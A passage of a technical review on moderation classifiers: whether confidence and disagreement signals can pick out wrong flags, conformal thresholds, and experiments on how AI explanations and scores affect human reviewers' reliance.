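Labels from the platform's own content are the more direct remedy, and even a small number can help. When Liu and colleagues fitted Llama Guard 3's temperature on XSTest, its ECE on the WildGuardMix responses rose from 11.1% to 13.0%. When they fitted it on 100 labelled examples from WildGuardMix instead, the ECE fell to 8.6%. On prompts, the XSTest temperature barely changed the ECE, while the 100 examples lowered it from 20.5% to 16.4%. Most of the error on prompts remained because a single temperature can't correct a guard that is too confident about some kinds of prompt and not confident enough about others.

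## Whether an uncertainty estimate can pick out the wrong flags

A review tool can withhold explanations for the least confident tenth of its flags, or escalate those flags, even if its confidence scores are badly calibrated. The scores only have to be generally lower for wrong flags than for right ones.

### Risk and coverage on six decisions

Suppose a classifier makes six decisions, sorted here by confidence. Each row shows what happens if the platform automates that decision and every one above it, and sends the rest to reviewers. Coverage is the share of decisions the platform automates, and risk is the error rate among them.

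| Confidence | Decision | Coverage | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | right | 1/6 | 0 |
| 0.97 | right | 2/6 | 0 |
| 0.96 | wrong | 3/6 | 0.33 |
| 0.93 | right | 4/6 | 0.25 |
| 0.91 | right | 5/6 | 0.20 |
| 0.90 | wrong | 6/6 | 0.33 |

Plotting risk against coverage gives the risk-coverage curve. The area under it (AURC) is the average of the last column, here 0.19, and lower is better. If the two wrong decisions had the lowest confidence, the AURC would be 0.09. A random order would give 0.33 on average, the same as the overall error rate. The calibration is poor, since the average confidence is 0.94 and only 67% of the decisions are right. But if the least confident decision is sent for review, the error rate among the rest is 0.20, down from 0.33 for all the decisions.

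Temperature scaling can improve that calibration without changing the ranking. It divides the gap between the two logits by the same positive number $T$ for every item, so a decision with a larger gap still gets a higher confidence. With $T = 3$, the top score falls from 0.99 to 0.82 and the bottom one from 0.90 to 0.68, but the same items go to review. Ranking by entropy instead of confidence also selects the same items, because the entropy of a yes-or-no decision falls as confidence rises. The order can change if the platform fits a separate temperature for each forum or uses a correction that moves scores across 0.5.

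The AURC also depends on how many errors there are. In a large set with error rate $e$, a perfect ranking keeps the risk at zero until coverage exceeds $1-e$, which gives an area of

$$e + (1-e)\ln(1-e)$$

A random ranking gives an AURC of $e$. Comparing a model's AURC with these two values shows how well the model ranks its errors, separately from how many it makes.

### Errors that remain after review of the least confident half

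Hu measured error ranking for the same six general-purpose models whose calibration varied widely. The table gives error rates in percent for all decisions and for the most confident 80% and 50%. The next column, calculated from these rates, gives the share of all errors in the most confident half, where no reviewer would see them.

| Model | All | Top 80% | Top 50% | Errors left in the top half | AURC |
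|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 13.6 | 7.3 | 4.4 | 16 | 0.048 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 17.3 | 12.6 | 8.4 | 24 | 0.082 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 20.5 | 13.7 | 8.4 | 20 | 0.096 |
| Mistral-7B | 25.5 | 20.9 | 12.0 | 24 | 0.137 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 32.2 | 29.0 | 24.7 | 38 | 0.246 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 46.4 | 43.3 | 33.2 | 36 | 0.300 |

A random half would contain 50% of the errors, so confidence did better than chance for every model. OLMo had the lowest calibration error of the five models in Hu's main ranking, but its confidence was the worst at separating errors from correct answers. Its AURC was only 29% of the way from that of a random ranking to that of a perfect one. Llama had by far the highest calibration error, but its AURC was 49% of the way, and Qwen2.5-32B's was 70%.

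Hu also ranked the decisions within each of the seven datasets and averaged the results. For OLMo, this gave an error rate of 19.3% in the confident half, instead of 24.7%. The difference was smaller for the other models. OLMo's scores aren't fully comparable between kinds of content, so a platform might do better with a separate review queue for each kind than with a single queue.

The ranking also depends on where the confidence comes from. Token probabilities gave the best (lowest) AURC for all six models. For OLMo, it was 0.246, against 0.305 for the model's stated confidence. Hu also generated five answers to each item and used their agreement as the score, which did much worse than token probabilities for most models. With only five answers, many items tie, and a model that is wrong for a systematic reason will repeat its mistake.

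These results are encouraging, but they don't quite show that confidence can separate right flags from wrong ones, which is what a reviewer of flags needs. Hu ranked flags and passes together, and most of OLMo's errors were harmful items it had passed. Also, half of the items were harmful, and few platforms could have people review half of everything.

### A second model that predicts errors

Bachar and colleagues trained a second model to predict when a language model's moderation decision is wrong. They tested it on nine general-purpose models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, which are old by now. Seven of the nine researchers work at Zefr, a moderation company, so they have a commercial interest in the result.

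The second model combines three kinds of signal. It uses the probabilities of the possible answers, including the highest one, the gap between the top two and the entropy. It also uses the confidence that the language model states, and whether the model called the evidence or the definition inconclusive. If $f(x_i)$ is the list of signals for item $i$, and $z_i$ is 1 for a right decision and 0 for a wrong one, training minimises

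$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\bigl(z_i - w^{\top} f(x_i) - b\bigr)^2 + \lambda \lVert w \rVert^2$$

This is ridge regression, a linear model with a penalty on large weights. Several of the signals nearly duplicate each other, and without the penalty the model might give two of them huge weights with opposite signs. A further step converts the output into a probability that the decision is right. Items whose probability falls below a threshold go to a reviewer.

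On OpenAI's moderation dataset, the combined signals ranked errors better than the best single signal for all seven models tested. AUROC, which here measures how well a score separates right decisions from wrong ones, rose from 0.84 to 0.93 for GPT-4o mini but only from 0.905 to 0.906 for GPT-4o. On 1,500 short videos in twelve languages, the combination beat the best single signal for three of nine models. For Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, AUROC fell from 0.75 to 0.68. Each video test contained only 45 wrong decisions, so small differences there mean little.

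The researchers chose the threshold by cost. They assumed that a review costs 0.64 times as much as an error nobody catches, and estimated the cost of an error from the business lost when dissatisfied customers leave. The cost to a person whose post the platform wrongly removes isn't part of the calculation. Their formula, with the terms renamed, is

$$C = c_{\text{error}}\cdot\text{missed} + (c_{\text{review}} - c_{\text{error}})\cdot\text{caught} + c_{\text{review}}\cdot\text{needless}$$

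where "needless" counts reviews of right decisions. This credits a caught error twice, because the error already adds nothing to the first term and the second term then subtracts its cost as well. The full cost of errors and reviews is

$$C_{\text{full}} = c_{\text{error}}\cdot\text{missed} + c_{\text{review}}\cdot(\text{caught} + \text{needless})$$

The next table compares the two rules for GPT-4o mini on OpenAI's dataset. The number of errors each rule caught, out of 150, follows from its published F1 score and number of reviews. The last column gives the full cost, counting each missed error as 1 and each review as 0.64.

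| Rule | Reviews | Errors caught | Reported cost | Full cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 0 | 0 | $127 | 150 |
| Gap between the top two answers | 331 | 117 | $132 | 245 |
| Combined signals | 148 | 105 | $38 | 140 |

Bachar and colleagues report that the combination cut costs by 71% compared with the best single signal. The full cost falls by 43%, which is still a large saving, but it is only 7% below the cost of having no reviewers, because at these prices a review costs almost two thirds as much as an error. The error detection is more impressive. Of the 148 reviews, 105 found a wrong decision, compared with about 25 if the items had been chosen at random.

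For other models, some of the reduction in review can't come from better ranking. With GPT-4o, the combination ranked errors about as well as the highest answer probability did, but it sent 151 items to review instead of 275. The difference comes mainly from where the threshold fell, and a platform could move the threshold on a single signal too. The combination also requires labeled data, about 3,500 training examples for this dataset.

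Bachar and colleagues also had the models reason in three steps before answering. They say this inflated confidence and harmed calibration, so they left the reasoning signals out, but they give no figures. In Hu's results, however, a version of Llama trained to reason had a better AURC, 0.121 instead of 0.300. Both findings may be right, because asking an ordinary model to write out three steps is different from training a model to reason.

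### Disagreement between equally accurate models

The signals so far come from a single model, which can give high confidence to a label that another equally good model would reverse. Researchers call this disagreement predictive multiplicity. *Algorithmic Arbitrariness in Content Moderation* (Gomez, Machado and colleagues, 2024), an early study of the problem in moderation, trained the same toxicity classifier 40 times, changing only the random seed, and kept the 35 versions that were about as accurate as a public reference model.

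Their main measure, arbitrariness, is the share of statements on which at least two of the models disagree. On one large dataset it was 34% overall, 38% for statements about race, and 20% for misogynistic or misandrist ones. When models disagree on a statement, whether the platform removes it can depend on an arbitrarily chosen random number, which Gomez and colleagues compare to a judge flipping a coin.

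The comparison is too strong for many of these statements, because one dissenting model out of 35 counts as much as an even split. Suppose each model had a 1% chance of dissenting on any statement. At least one model would then dissent on about 30% of statements, although any two models would disagree on only 2%. The researchers' other measure avoids this problem. If $k$ of $M$ models flag a statement, the share of pairs that disagree about it is

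$$\frac{2k(M-k)}{M(M-1)}$$

With 35 models, the disagreement is 0.06 when one model differs from the rest and 0.51 when they split 17 to 18. Gomez and colleagues report that this disagreement was high too. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026), a study of criminal risk scores, cautions more generally that the problem may be far less severe than worst-case analysis suggests, because its severity depends on how much the models' predictions overlap.

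Both measures also ignore how far apart the scores are. If one model scores a post 0.49 and another 0.51, they count as disagreeing, although they say nearly the same thing about it. For this reason, Hsu and Calmon (2022), in *Rashomon Capacity*, measure the spread of the scores themselves:

$$2^{C}, \qquad C = \max_{w}\Bigl[H\Bigl(\sum_m w_m p_m\Bigr) - \sum_m w_m H(p_m)\Bigr]$$

The bracket is the epistemic part of the entropy, maximized over the model weights $w_m$. For a yes-or-no decision, the result ranges from 1, when the models' scores are identical, to 2, when one model is certain of "yes" and another of "no". Scores of 0.49 and 0.51 for one post give 1.0002, while scores of 0.05, 0.5 and 0.95 for another give 1.64. A review tool that escalates posts by this measure would not escalate the first.

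None of these figures measure how often the disputed flags are wrong. In medical data, *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025) found that models disagree less on cases they usually get right, so disagreement is some indication of error. But the paper stresses that agreement doesn't make an answer correct. Disagreement isn't a reliable sign of ambiguity either, since Gomez and colleagues found that models often disagreed about statements on which human annotators were unanimous.

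### Disagreement between versions of one text

Software can also reword a post and check whether the classifier's decision changes. Thimma Krishnaram, Hu and Saravanan (2026) tested this in *When Surface Form Changes Moderation Decisions*, using posts that mix Tamil and English. Hu also ran the tests of general-purpose models. The researchers generated the mixed posts automatically from labelled English ones, checked a sample by hand and discarded about a quarter. This left 3,017 test posts, each in English, Tamil and the mixed form.

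The researchers trained their classifier, a multilingual BERT, only on the English posts. The software allows a post that scores below 0.031, flags one that scores above 0.80 and sends the rest to review. The researchers set these thresholds on English posts and did not change them afterwards. The action differed between the English and mixed versions of the same post 27% of the time.

They then compared two ways to catch the errors. A confidence rule sends a post to review if the classifier's confidence is below 0.965. A disagreement rule runs both the altered post and its English original through the classifier and sends the post to review if the actions differ. All figures are percentages.

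| Posts and rule | Hateful posts allowed | Harmless posts flagged | Posts sent to review |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 4.0 | 6.9 | 13.8 |
| Mixed | 1.1 | 10.4 | 29.7 |
| Mixed, confidence rule | 1.6 | 3.2 | 41.7 |
| Mixed, disagreement rule | 0.3 | 4.6 | 35.5 |
| Tamil | 0.9 | 6.0 | 63.7 |
| Tamil, confidence rule | 1.2 | 0.7 | 78.6 |
| Tamil, disagreement rule | 0.5 | 1.4 | 67.5 |

The classifier's score reacts to unfamiliar language. Most Tamil posts scored in the middle band and went to review. Mixed posts are more troublesome because the classifier recognises part of the text. Of the harmless posts that had gone to review in English, 28% were confidently misclassified in the mixed version, with scores above 0.80.

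Confidence failed badly for another classifier, MetaHateBERT. When the posts changed from English to the mixed form, its rate of flagging harmless posts rose from 2.9% to 43.6%, while the share it sent to review fell slightly, from 46.3% to 44.3%. Someone monitoring only the length of the review queue would have missed the problem. Comparing the two versions of each post would have revealed it, because the classifier's actions differed between them 61% of the time.

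The disagreement rule flags more harmless mixed posts than the confidence rule, but it allows fewer hateful ones and needs fewer reviews. This is promising, though the test is easier than real use because the second version is the original English post, in effect a perfect translation. A platform would have to translate mixed posts itself, and its translations would contain mistakes. Both rules also send more posts to review when people mix languages, so those people would wait longer for a decision.

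### Disagreement between people

Some flags are doubtful because people disagree about whether the post breaks the rule. *Two Uncertainties Are Not One* (Yadav, October 2026), by a researcher at Google, examines whether a classifier's confidence reveals this disagreement. Yadav tested a cheap commercial model, which he does not name, on 142,658 comments from news sites. The dataset gives the share of human raters who called each comment toxic, and a comment is most contested when that share is half.

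The model answered ten yes-or-no questions about each comment and gave a probability for each answer. One asked whether the comment was toxic. Six asked about particular kinds of toxicity, such as threats, insults and attacks on identity, and three about sarcasm, coded language and whether the comment targets a person. Yadav compared two measures of uncertainty. The model's own uncertainty is how close its main answer $p$ is to 0.5:

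$$u = 1 - |2p - 1|$$

The other measure, which he calls decomposition-spread, is the average entropy of the six answers about kinds of toxicity. It is high when the model is unsure about several of them.

The model's own uncertainty did not help find contested comments, with an AUROC of 0.46, slightly worse than chance, for picking out the quarter with the most human disagreement. The model gave one sarcastic comment a toxicity score of 0.96, although only 30% of raters called it toxic. Decomposition-spread had an AUROC of 0.75. Yadav used the three questions about sarcasm, coded language and targets in the same way, and they did hardly better than chance, so asking more questions isn't enough.

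When the aim was to reduce the cost of mistakes, the result was reversed. Yadav assumed that leaving up a toxic comment costs 5, removing a harmless one costs 1, and a human review costs 0.5. He treated the share of raters who called a comment toxic as the probability that it is:

| Share of raters who call it toxic | Expected cost of leaving it | Expected cost of removing it | Cost of review |
|---|---|---|---|
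| 1/6 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.5 |
| 1/2 | 2.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Review saves nothing on the most contested comments, because removing them costs no more than reviewing them. It saves the most when about one rater in six calls a comment toxic, because leaving the comment up and removing it then cost the same. With these costs, the comments worth escalating are mostly ones that people consider harmless.

Yadav measured the area under a curve like the risk-coverage curve, but with cost in place of errors, so lower is better. Escalating comments at random gave an area of 0.546, and the best possible choice of comments gave 0.417. The model's own uncertainty gave 0.504, about a third of the possible improvement over random, and decomposition-spread gave 0.542. The model's own uncertainty also did better in 12 of 15 combinations of costs.

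But that success was partly luck. The model is overconfident about toxicity, and when Yadav recalibrated it, a raw score of 0.5 corresponded to only 0.24. Comments with raw scores near 0.5 were therefore close to the point where review saves most. Unlike temperature scaling, this recalibration moves scores across 0.5, so it changes which comments count as uncertain. Escalating the comments closest to 0.5 after recalibration gave 0.554, worse than random. A platform with calibrated probabilities should instead escalate the comments with the highest expected cost under the better of its two automatic actions. This gave 0.505 here and doesn't depend on a lucky error in the scores.

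Despite its AUROC of 0.75, decomposition-spread does not help with every classifier or dataset. On 435 comments that several systems scored, it helped two general-purpose models but made things worse for Perspective, Google's toxicity classifier. Perspective had been trained on the same dataset, and its own confidence already tracked human disagreement with an AUROC of 0.75. On 7,599 comments from another source, labeled for hate speech instead of toxicity, decomposition-spread had an AUROC of 0.52. Yadav attributes this to the six questions no longer matching the reasons people disagreed. A platform would have to find questions that fit its own rules and check them against several human labels per post.

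Moderators disagree with each other, as paid raters do. *The Gray Area* (2026) examined contested decisions on Reddit and how often a language model's prediction matched the individual moderator's decision. Predictions were more likely to match on topics specific to a community, possibly because the model had the community's rules as input. The study found no such advantage for borderline content, such as subtle trolling, and calls such content a blind spot for language models.

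### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction sets the escalation threshold so that the software meets a chosen error rate. Yadav points out that it works with any uncertainty signal and doesn't determine which one to use.

The platform first labels $n$ posts that the classifier didn't train on. For each one, the software records 1 minus the probability that the classifier gave to the correct label, so a large number means a bad mistake. It sorts these numbers from smallest to largest and takes the one at position

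$$\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$$

as the threshold $q$, where $\alpha$ is the error rate the platform will accept. For a new post, it keeps every label with a probability of at least $1-q$. If exactly one label remains, the software acts on it, and otherwise the post goes to a reviewer.

With 99 labelled posts and $\alpha = 0.1$, the threshold is the 90th number. If that number is 0.70, the software keeps any label with a probability of at least 0.30. The toy classifier gives "kill presentation" a 0.52 chance of being a threat and a 0.48 chance of being harmless, so both labels stay and a person decides. It gives "kill you" a 0.88 chance of being a threat, so only the "threat" label stays.

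The method guarantees that the correct label is among those kept at least 90% of the time. This holds for any classifier, however poor its calibration, as long as the new post is exchangeable with the labelled ones. The new post's number is then equally likely to fall at any of the 100 positions in the combined order, so it has a 90% chance of being among the first 90. With a bad classifier, the software has to keep both labels for more posts.

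The guarantee is an average over all posts, and flags are usually a small minority of them. If the software flags 50 of 1,000 posts without review, all 50 flags could be wrong even if the correct label was kept for 95% of posts. The platform can set separate thresholds for harmful and harmless posts so that the guarantee holds within each group, but this isn't enough when violations are rare. Among 950 harmless posts, a 10% error rate allows 95 to be left with only the label "threat", and there are at most 50 real threats. About two thirds of the unreviewed flags could then be wrong without violating the guarantee.

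The guarantee no longer holds when the content shifts. On the gaming forum, 60 of the 100 posts that said "kill you" were harmless. With a threshold set on ordinary posts, the software keeps "threat" as the only label for all 100 and is wrong about those 60. Attackers break the assumption on purpose by trying different wordings until one gets through, so the post that gets through isn't a random draw from anything the platform has labelled.

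New labels restore the guarantee as long as the content doesn't change again. If the platform used the hundred labelled forum posts to set the threshold, $q$ would rise to 0.88, posts with "kill you" would keep both labels, and all of them would go to a reviewer. This is safe but not very helpful, because the method can't separate the forty threats from the sixty jokes when they all have the same score.

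### Unfamiliar, ambiguous and confidently wrong flags

Comparing versions of a post is the best-supported way to pick out wrong flags on unfamiliar content, although the evidence comes from only one pair of languages and used ready-made translations. A low confidence score is a weaker sign, because it caught most of the posts written entirely in Tamil but missed many false flags on text that was only partly familiar to the classifier. Disagreement between retrained models should help in principle, since gaps in the training data leave room for the models to differ. A platform would have to test this on its own flags, because the moderation study measured how often models conflict, not whether the conflicts occur on unfamiliar posts.

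To identify ambiguous content, a tool needs a signal that someone has checked against human disagreement. A specialised classifier's own confidence may be enough if it was trained on similar comments. For a general-purpose model, asking several narrower questions can work better, but only if they cover what people disagree about. Confidence that ranks errors well can still miss ambiguous posts, so a tool that uses it to mark a flag as "contested" would often be wrong.

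These signals would probably all fail to identify the jokes on the gaming forum as wrong flags, because the context that makes them harmless is outside the post. Retrained copies of the toy classifier would have learned from the same ordinary posts. A translation would still read as a threat, and a narrower question about threats would probably get the same confident answer.

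## How explanations affect reviewers when the classifier is wrong

If no signal shows that the flags on the gaming forum's jokes are wrong, only a reviewer can catch the errors, and an explanation may help or hinder the reviewer. The argument for withholding explanations depends on the assumption that they mislead reviewers, and the argument for showing them on the assumption that reviewers notice when an explanation makes no sense.

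Reviewers over-rely on a classifier when they uphold its wrong flags, and under-rely on it when they dismiss its correct ones. Some would have made the same mistake without the classifier, so researchers either compare them with people who had no help, or ask people to decide before seeing the classifier's advice and count how many then change their decision.

### Average accuracy and wrong flags

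Explanations can raise reviewers' average accuracy and still lead them to uphold more wrong flags. Suppose reviewers judge 100 flags, of which 80 are right:

| | No explanation | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Right flags upheld, out of 80 | 60 | 74 |
| Wrong flags dismissed, out of 20 | 14 | 8 |
| Correct decisions, out of 100 | 74 | 82 |

With explanations, reviewers' average accuracy rises from 74% to 82% because they dismiss fewer correct flags. But the number of wrong flags they uphold doubles, from 6 to 12.

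The average also depends on how many of the flags are wrong. If these reviewers upheld correct flags and dismissed wrong ones at the same rates in a queue where half the flags were wrong, the explanation would lower their accuracy from about 73% to 66%. A platform that sends people only the flags its classifier is unsure about has a queue more like this. An experiment with no wrong advice, such as the wine-judging experiment in *Show or Suppress?*, can't detect over-reliance.

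### Wrong explanations in moderation and fact-checking

In *BIASX* (Zhang, Nanduri and colleagues, 2023), 454 crowdworkers acted as moderators. Each worker judged 30 posts on a four-step scale from "allow" to "block". Ten posts were easy. The other twenty were hard, and a toxicity classifier had misclassified them, passing ten toxic posts and labelling ten harmless ones toxic.

One group of workers saw no explanation, and another saw only the name of the group that a post might target. The other two groups saw an explanation in sentences, written either by the language model GPT-3.5 or by experts. The explanation stated the stereotype that a toxic post implied, or said why a harmless post was harmless. The table gives the workers' accuracy in percent. The figures for no explanation are calculated from the gains the paper reports.

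| Posts | No explanation | Model's explanation | Experts' explanation | Model's explanations that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard, toxic | 56.9 | 56.4 | 64.1 | 60 |
| Hard, harmless | 72.4 | 77.7 | 80.1 | 90 |
| Easy | 97.8 | 98.0 | 97.0 | 100 |
| All | 75.7 | 77.4 | 80.4 | 83.3 |

The model's explanations produced an average gain of 2.4 points across both kinds of hard post. The paper's abstract reports this as the gain on hard toxic posts alone, but the other figures imply a slight loss on those. Four of the ten explanations for the hard toxic posts were wrong, and the good and bad effects roughly cancelled out. A correct explanation of a subtle stereotype about transgender people raised the share of workers who caught it from about 40% to 60%. When the model explained another toxic post as harmless, the share who judged it correctly fell from 55.4% to 39.8%.

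The experts' explanations were always right, so their success shows only that correct explanations help. The ten harmless posts most closely resemble wrong flags, but nearly all the explanations workers read for these posts argued that they were harmless. A tool that explains the classifier's own decision would instead give the reviewer an argument for the flag.

Explanations also slowed workers down. The median time per post was 10.6 seconds without an explanation and about 15 seconds with one. Workers who saw only the name of the targeted group took almost as long (14.6 seconds), although they had just a word or two more to read. The researchers attributed the extra time to more thinking, which in this case did not make the workers more accurate.

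Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) studied many more wrong explanations in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*. Their 80 crowdworkers, 16 for each of five displays, each judged whether 20 claims were true. That makes 1,600 judgments, though the paper gives 1,500. ChatGPT wrote the explanations from Wikipedia passages and reached the right verdict on 78% of the claims. The table gives people's accuracy in percent. The last column averages the other two, which is what accuracy would be if half of the explanations were wrong and people behaved the same way.

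| What people saw | ChatGPT right | ChatGPT wrong | If half were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the claim | 61 | 49 | 55 |
| Wikipedia passages | 79 | 54 | 66.5 |
| Explanation | 87 | 35 | 61 |
| Arguments for both sides | 73 | 56 | 64.5 |
| Passages and explanation | 87 | 43 | 65 |

Across all claims, explanations raised accuracy from 59% to 74%, about as much as the passages did (73%). People took about one minute per claim with an explanation and two and a half with the passages. But when the explanation was wrong, people did worse than those who had no help. By these figures, explanations give higher accuracy than passages only when fewer than about 30% of them are wrong, and about half of the flags that a calibrated classifier scores around 0.5 are wrong.

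When people did resist a wrong explanation, the most common reason, in 41% of those cases, was that it contradicted itself. People therefore notice at least some of the contradictions in explanations.

*Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) reports an experiment by Steyvers and colleagues with 301 participants, in which longer explanations from language models made people more confident in the answers but no better at spotting the wrong ones.

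### Confidence and explanations tested separately

A review tool often shows a score and an explanation together, so a change in reviewers' behaviour could come from either. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, were among the first to separate the two effects. They asked 72 crowdworkers to predict from census data whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. Participants first made their own prediction, then saw the model's prediction, its confidence, both or neither, depending on their group. They then chose whether to use the model's prediction or their own.

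The confidence scores were well calibrated. People who saw the scores used the model's prediction more often when its confidence was above 80%, and seemingly less often when it was below 60%. People who did not see them relied on the model about equally at every level. But the scores did not make the final predictions more accurate, probably because the cases the model was uncertain about were also difficult for people.

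In a second experiment, the researchers replaced the confidence score with a bar chart of Shapley values. With the charts, people relied on the model no more when it was confident than when it was unsure. Only nine people saw the charts, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect.

In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) used three datasets on which the AI was about as accurate as the participants. AI advice improved people's decisions, but adding an explanation did not improve them further. Explanations made people more likely to accept the advice whether or not it was right. *Engaging with AI* (2025) compared several aids and found that explanations in text or pictures did not significantly improve reliance. It reports that displayed confidence helped people follow right advice and reject wrong advice.

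The most useful experiment on this question is in *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), because it focuses on cases where the AI is unsure. The researchers, at Google DeepMind, built an AI that searches the web to check whether sentences written by the chat model Gemini are accurate. They selected the 280 sentences on which the AI's confidence was 0.62 or lower. The AI was right about 60.5% of these, while the majority vote of unaided people was right about 71.3%.

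Ten groups of about 72 crowdworkers each then saw different parts of the AI's output. On sentences the AI had judged correctly, people were right 71.3% of the time without help, 79.3% when they saw search results and quoted evidence, and 86% when they also saw the AI's reasoning and verdict. On sentences it had judged wrongly, the evidence did not lower accuracy (64.0%, against 61.5% without help), but adding the reasoning and verdict made people significantly less accurate than those without help.

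Showing the confidence score did not prevent over-reliance on the AI, even though the score was fairly well calibrated and the tool labelled low scores "low". People who saw the verdict and the score without any reasoning also over-relied on it. Among people who saw only the verdict, over-reliance was not statistically significant, but their accuracy was also slightly lower than without help, so the score may not have caused the harm.

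The fact-checking experiment supports withholding the classifier's reasoning on uncertain flags and giving reviewers evidence they can judge for themselves. For a flag, that evidence might be the rest of the conversation and the text of the rule, but not an attribution. The experiment is an imperfect guide because fact-checkers can often look up the answer, while reviewers can't look up whether "kill presentation" is a threat.

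### Explanations next to an unreliable score

Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, tested the effects of inaccurate confidence scores. They had 126 people identify cities from photos with advice, but no explanations, from an AI that was right 70% of the time. The AI's average displayed confidence was 60% for one group, 70% for another and 80% for the third.

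Only 11 of the 42 people who saw inflated scores noticed that the scores were too high. Advice improved people's accuracy by 11.9 percentage points when the scores were accurate, 7.2 when they were too high and 6.5 when they were too low. People who saw inflated scores followed more wrong advice, and those who saw scores that were too low rejected more correct advice.

The researchers then repeated the experiment with another 126 people, told them whether the AI was overconfident or underconfident, and gave them feedback during practice. About three quarters of those shown inaccurate confidence scores now recognised the problem. The warning reduced over-reliance on the overconfident AI, but people also rejected more of its correct advice, and their overall results did not improve. A label such as "this score is unreliable" may therefore only replace one kind of error with another.

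*Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) combined explanations with an unhelpful score. For each of eight claims, 208 crowdworkers decided whether to use an AI's verdict or do more research. One group read explanations of the verdict, another read explanations of the AI's uncertainty (for example, that two sources conflicted), and a third saw only the verdict and its certainty. Everyone could open two evidence documents.

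The researchers used equal numbers of right and wrong verdicts at high and low certainty, so certainty did not indicate which verdicts were right in this experiment, but people still responded to it. The table shows how often, in percent, they used the AI's verdict.

| Explanation | Verdict right | Verdict wrong | High certainty | Low certainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Of the uncertainty | 71 | 32 | 58 | 46 |
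| Of the verdict | 76 | 39 | 66 | 50 |
| None | 73 | 36 | 64 | 44 |

Certainty made a difference of 21 points without an explanation, 16 with an explanation of the verdict and 12 with an explanation of the uncertainty. The differences between the groups were not statistically significant, though they follow the pattern that supporters of explaining the uncertainty would hope for. There were only eight claims, so the content of a few of them could also have affected the results. Some participants found the explanations of uncertainty contradictory and confusing.

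*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis that includes the same experiment, also reports that people were more confident in their own decisions when the AI's certainty was high. The useless score therefore affected their confidence as well as their decisions. A platform can't assume that reviewers will ask for a second opinion on flags where an inflated score has misled them.

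In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2025) also paired explanations with inflated confidence in one part of their study, in which people answered science questions with help from a simulated AI. They tested whether an assistant should adapt its explanations to the user's trust, by arguing for its answer when trust is low and against it when trust is high. Adapting them this way reduced inappropriate reliance by up to 38%, but that is the best result across several settings, so it doesn't measure the benefit when confidence is inflated. Participants also learned the right answer after every question, which reviewers rarely do.

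None of these experiments appears to have told people that a score was unreliable and then varied whether they saw an explanation, so the evidence on that combination, which matters most for the gaming forum, is indirect. People tend not to notice when a score is bad, and they respond to it with or without an explanation. A warning can also make them distrust good advice.

### Judging first, arguments for both sides, and confidence alone

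A platform could ask reviewers to decide before they see the classifier's score and explanation. Jain and colleagues cite earlier work by Buçinca and colleagues in which deciding first reduced over-reliance. But many participants in experiments by Li and colleagues and by Srinivasan and Thomason still switched to wrong answers after deciding first. Everyone in those experiments decided first, so the results can't show how much worse people would have done without that step.

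Making an initial decision protects against over-reliance mainly when people are confident in their own answer. In an experiment in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people adopted the AI's answer 82% of the time when they were least confident in their own, and 36% of the time when they were most confident. A reviewer who is confident but wrong would therefore tend to reject a correct flag. Srinivasan and Thomason found that forced pauses also reduced over-reliance but not under-reliance.

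Content moderators usually know that a post is in the queue because the classifier flagged it, so their first decision isn't independent. To make it independent, the platform would have to mix in posts that the classifier passed and pay for the extra reviews.

Another remedy is to show the best argument for each side, which a guard model such as ARBITER already writes. For "kill you" on a gaming forum, the tool would argue both that the post is a threat and that it is ordinary talk between players. In the experiment by Si and colleagues, showing both sides raised participants' accuracy from 35% to 56% when the single explanation was wrong, but lowered it from 87% to 73% when it was right. By these figures, it improves overall accuracy only if more than 40% of the single explanations would be wrong. It also did no better than showing the Wikipedia passages.

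ChatGPT was told to argue for opposite conclusions. It sometimes invented a fact to support the wrong side, and some people believed it. At other times both arguments reached the same conclusion, and people sensibly took that as the answer. Jain and colleagues showed their participants two full arguments with opposite verdicts. This avoided over-reliance, but even when the AI was right, people did no better than they did without help. The display had twice as much text as any other, so many participants may have ignored it.

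Showing only the confidence score avoids giving reviewers misleading reasons, and the census experiment suggests that people use a calibrated score sensibly. Their decisions improve only if they also have information that the classifier lacks, such as how players on the forum talk. If the score is inflated, as it is for the jokes on the forum, removing the explanation leaves the reviewer with only the misleading score.

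### From crowdworkers to trained reviewers

Most of these participants were crowdworkers, who have less practice than professional moderators and lose little if they are wrong. In *Explainability and Hate Speech*, Calabrese, Neves and colleagues (2024) instead tested explanations with real social media moderators. The moderators often ignored generic explanations, which had no effect on their speed, but structured explanations reduced their decision time by 7.4%. Moderators can't be misled by explanations they ignore. Faster decisions aren't necessarily more accurate, though, so the time saved doesn't show whether structured explanations helped moderators catch more wrong flags.

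Expertise doesn't prevent over-reliance. Srinivasan and Thomason also tested medical doctors, who accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses when they trusted it highly and 8% when they trusted it less. The doctors rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses when their trust was low and 40% otherwise.

Practice can also change which displays are useful. Jain and colleagues repeated their experiment with raters from the same pool, who had become more practised and whose unaided accuracy across all sentences had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. On the sentences where the AI was unsure, evidence alone no longer helped these raters, and the full display with reasoning, verdict and confidence made them less accurate than they were with no help. If trained moderators resemble these raters, the classifier's explanations are less likely to help them than they were to help the crowdworkers, and more likely to reduce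 their accuracy.

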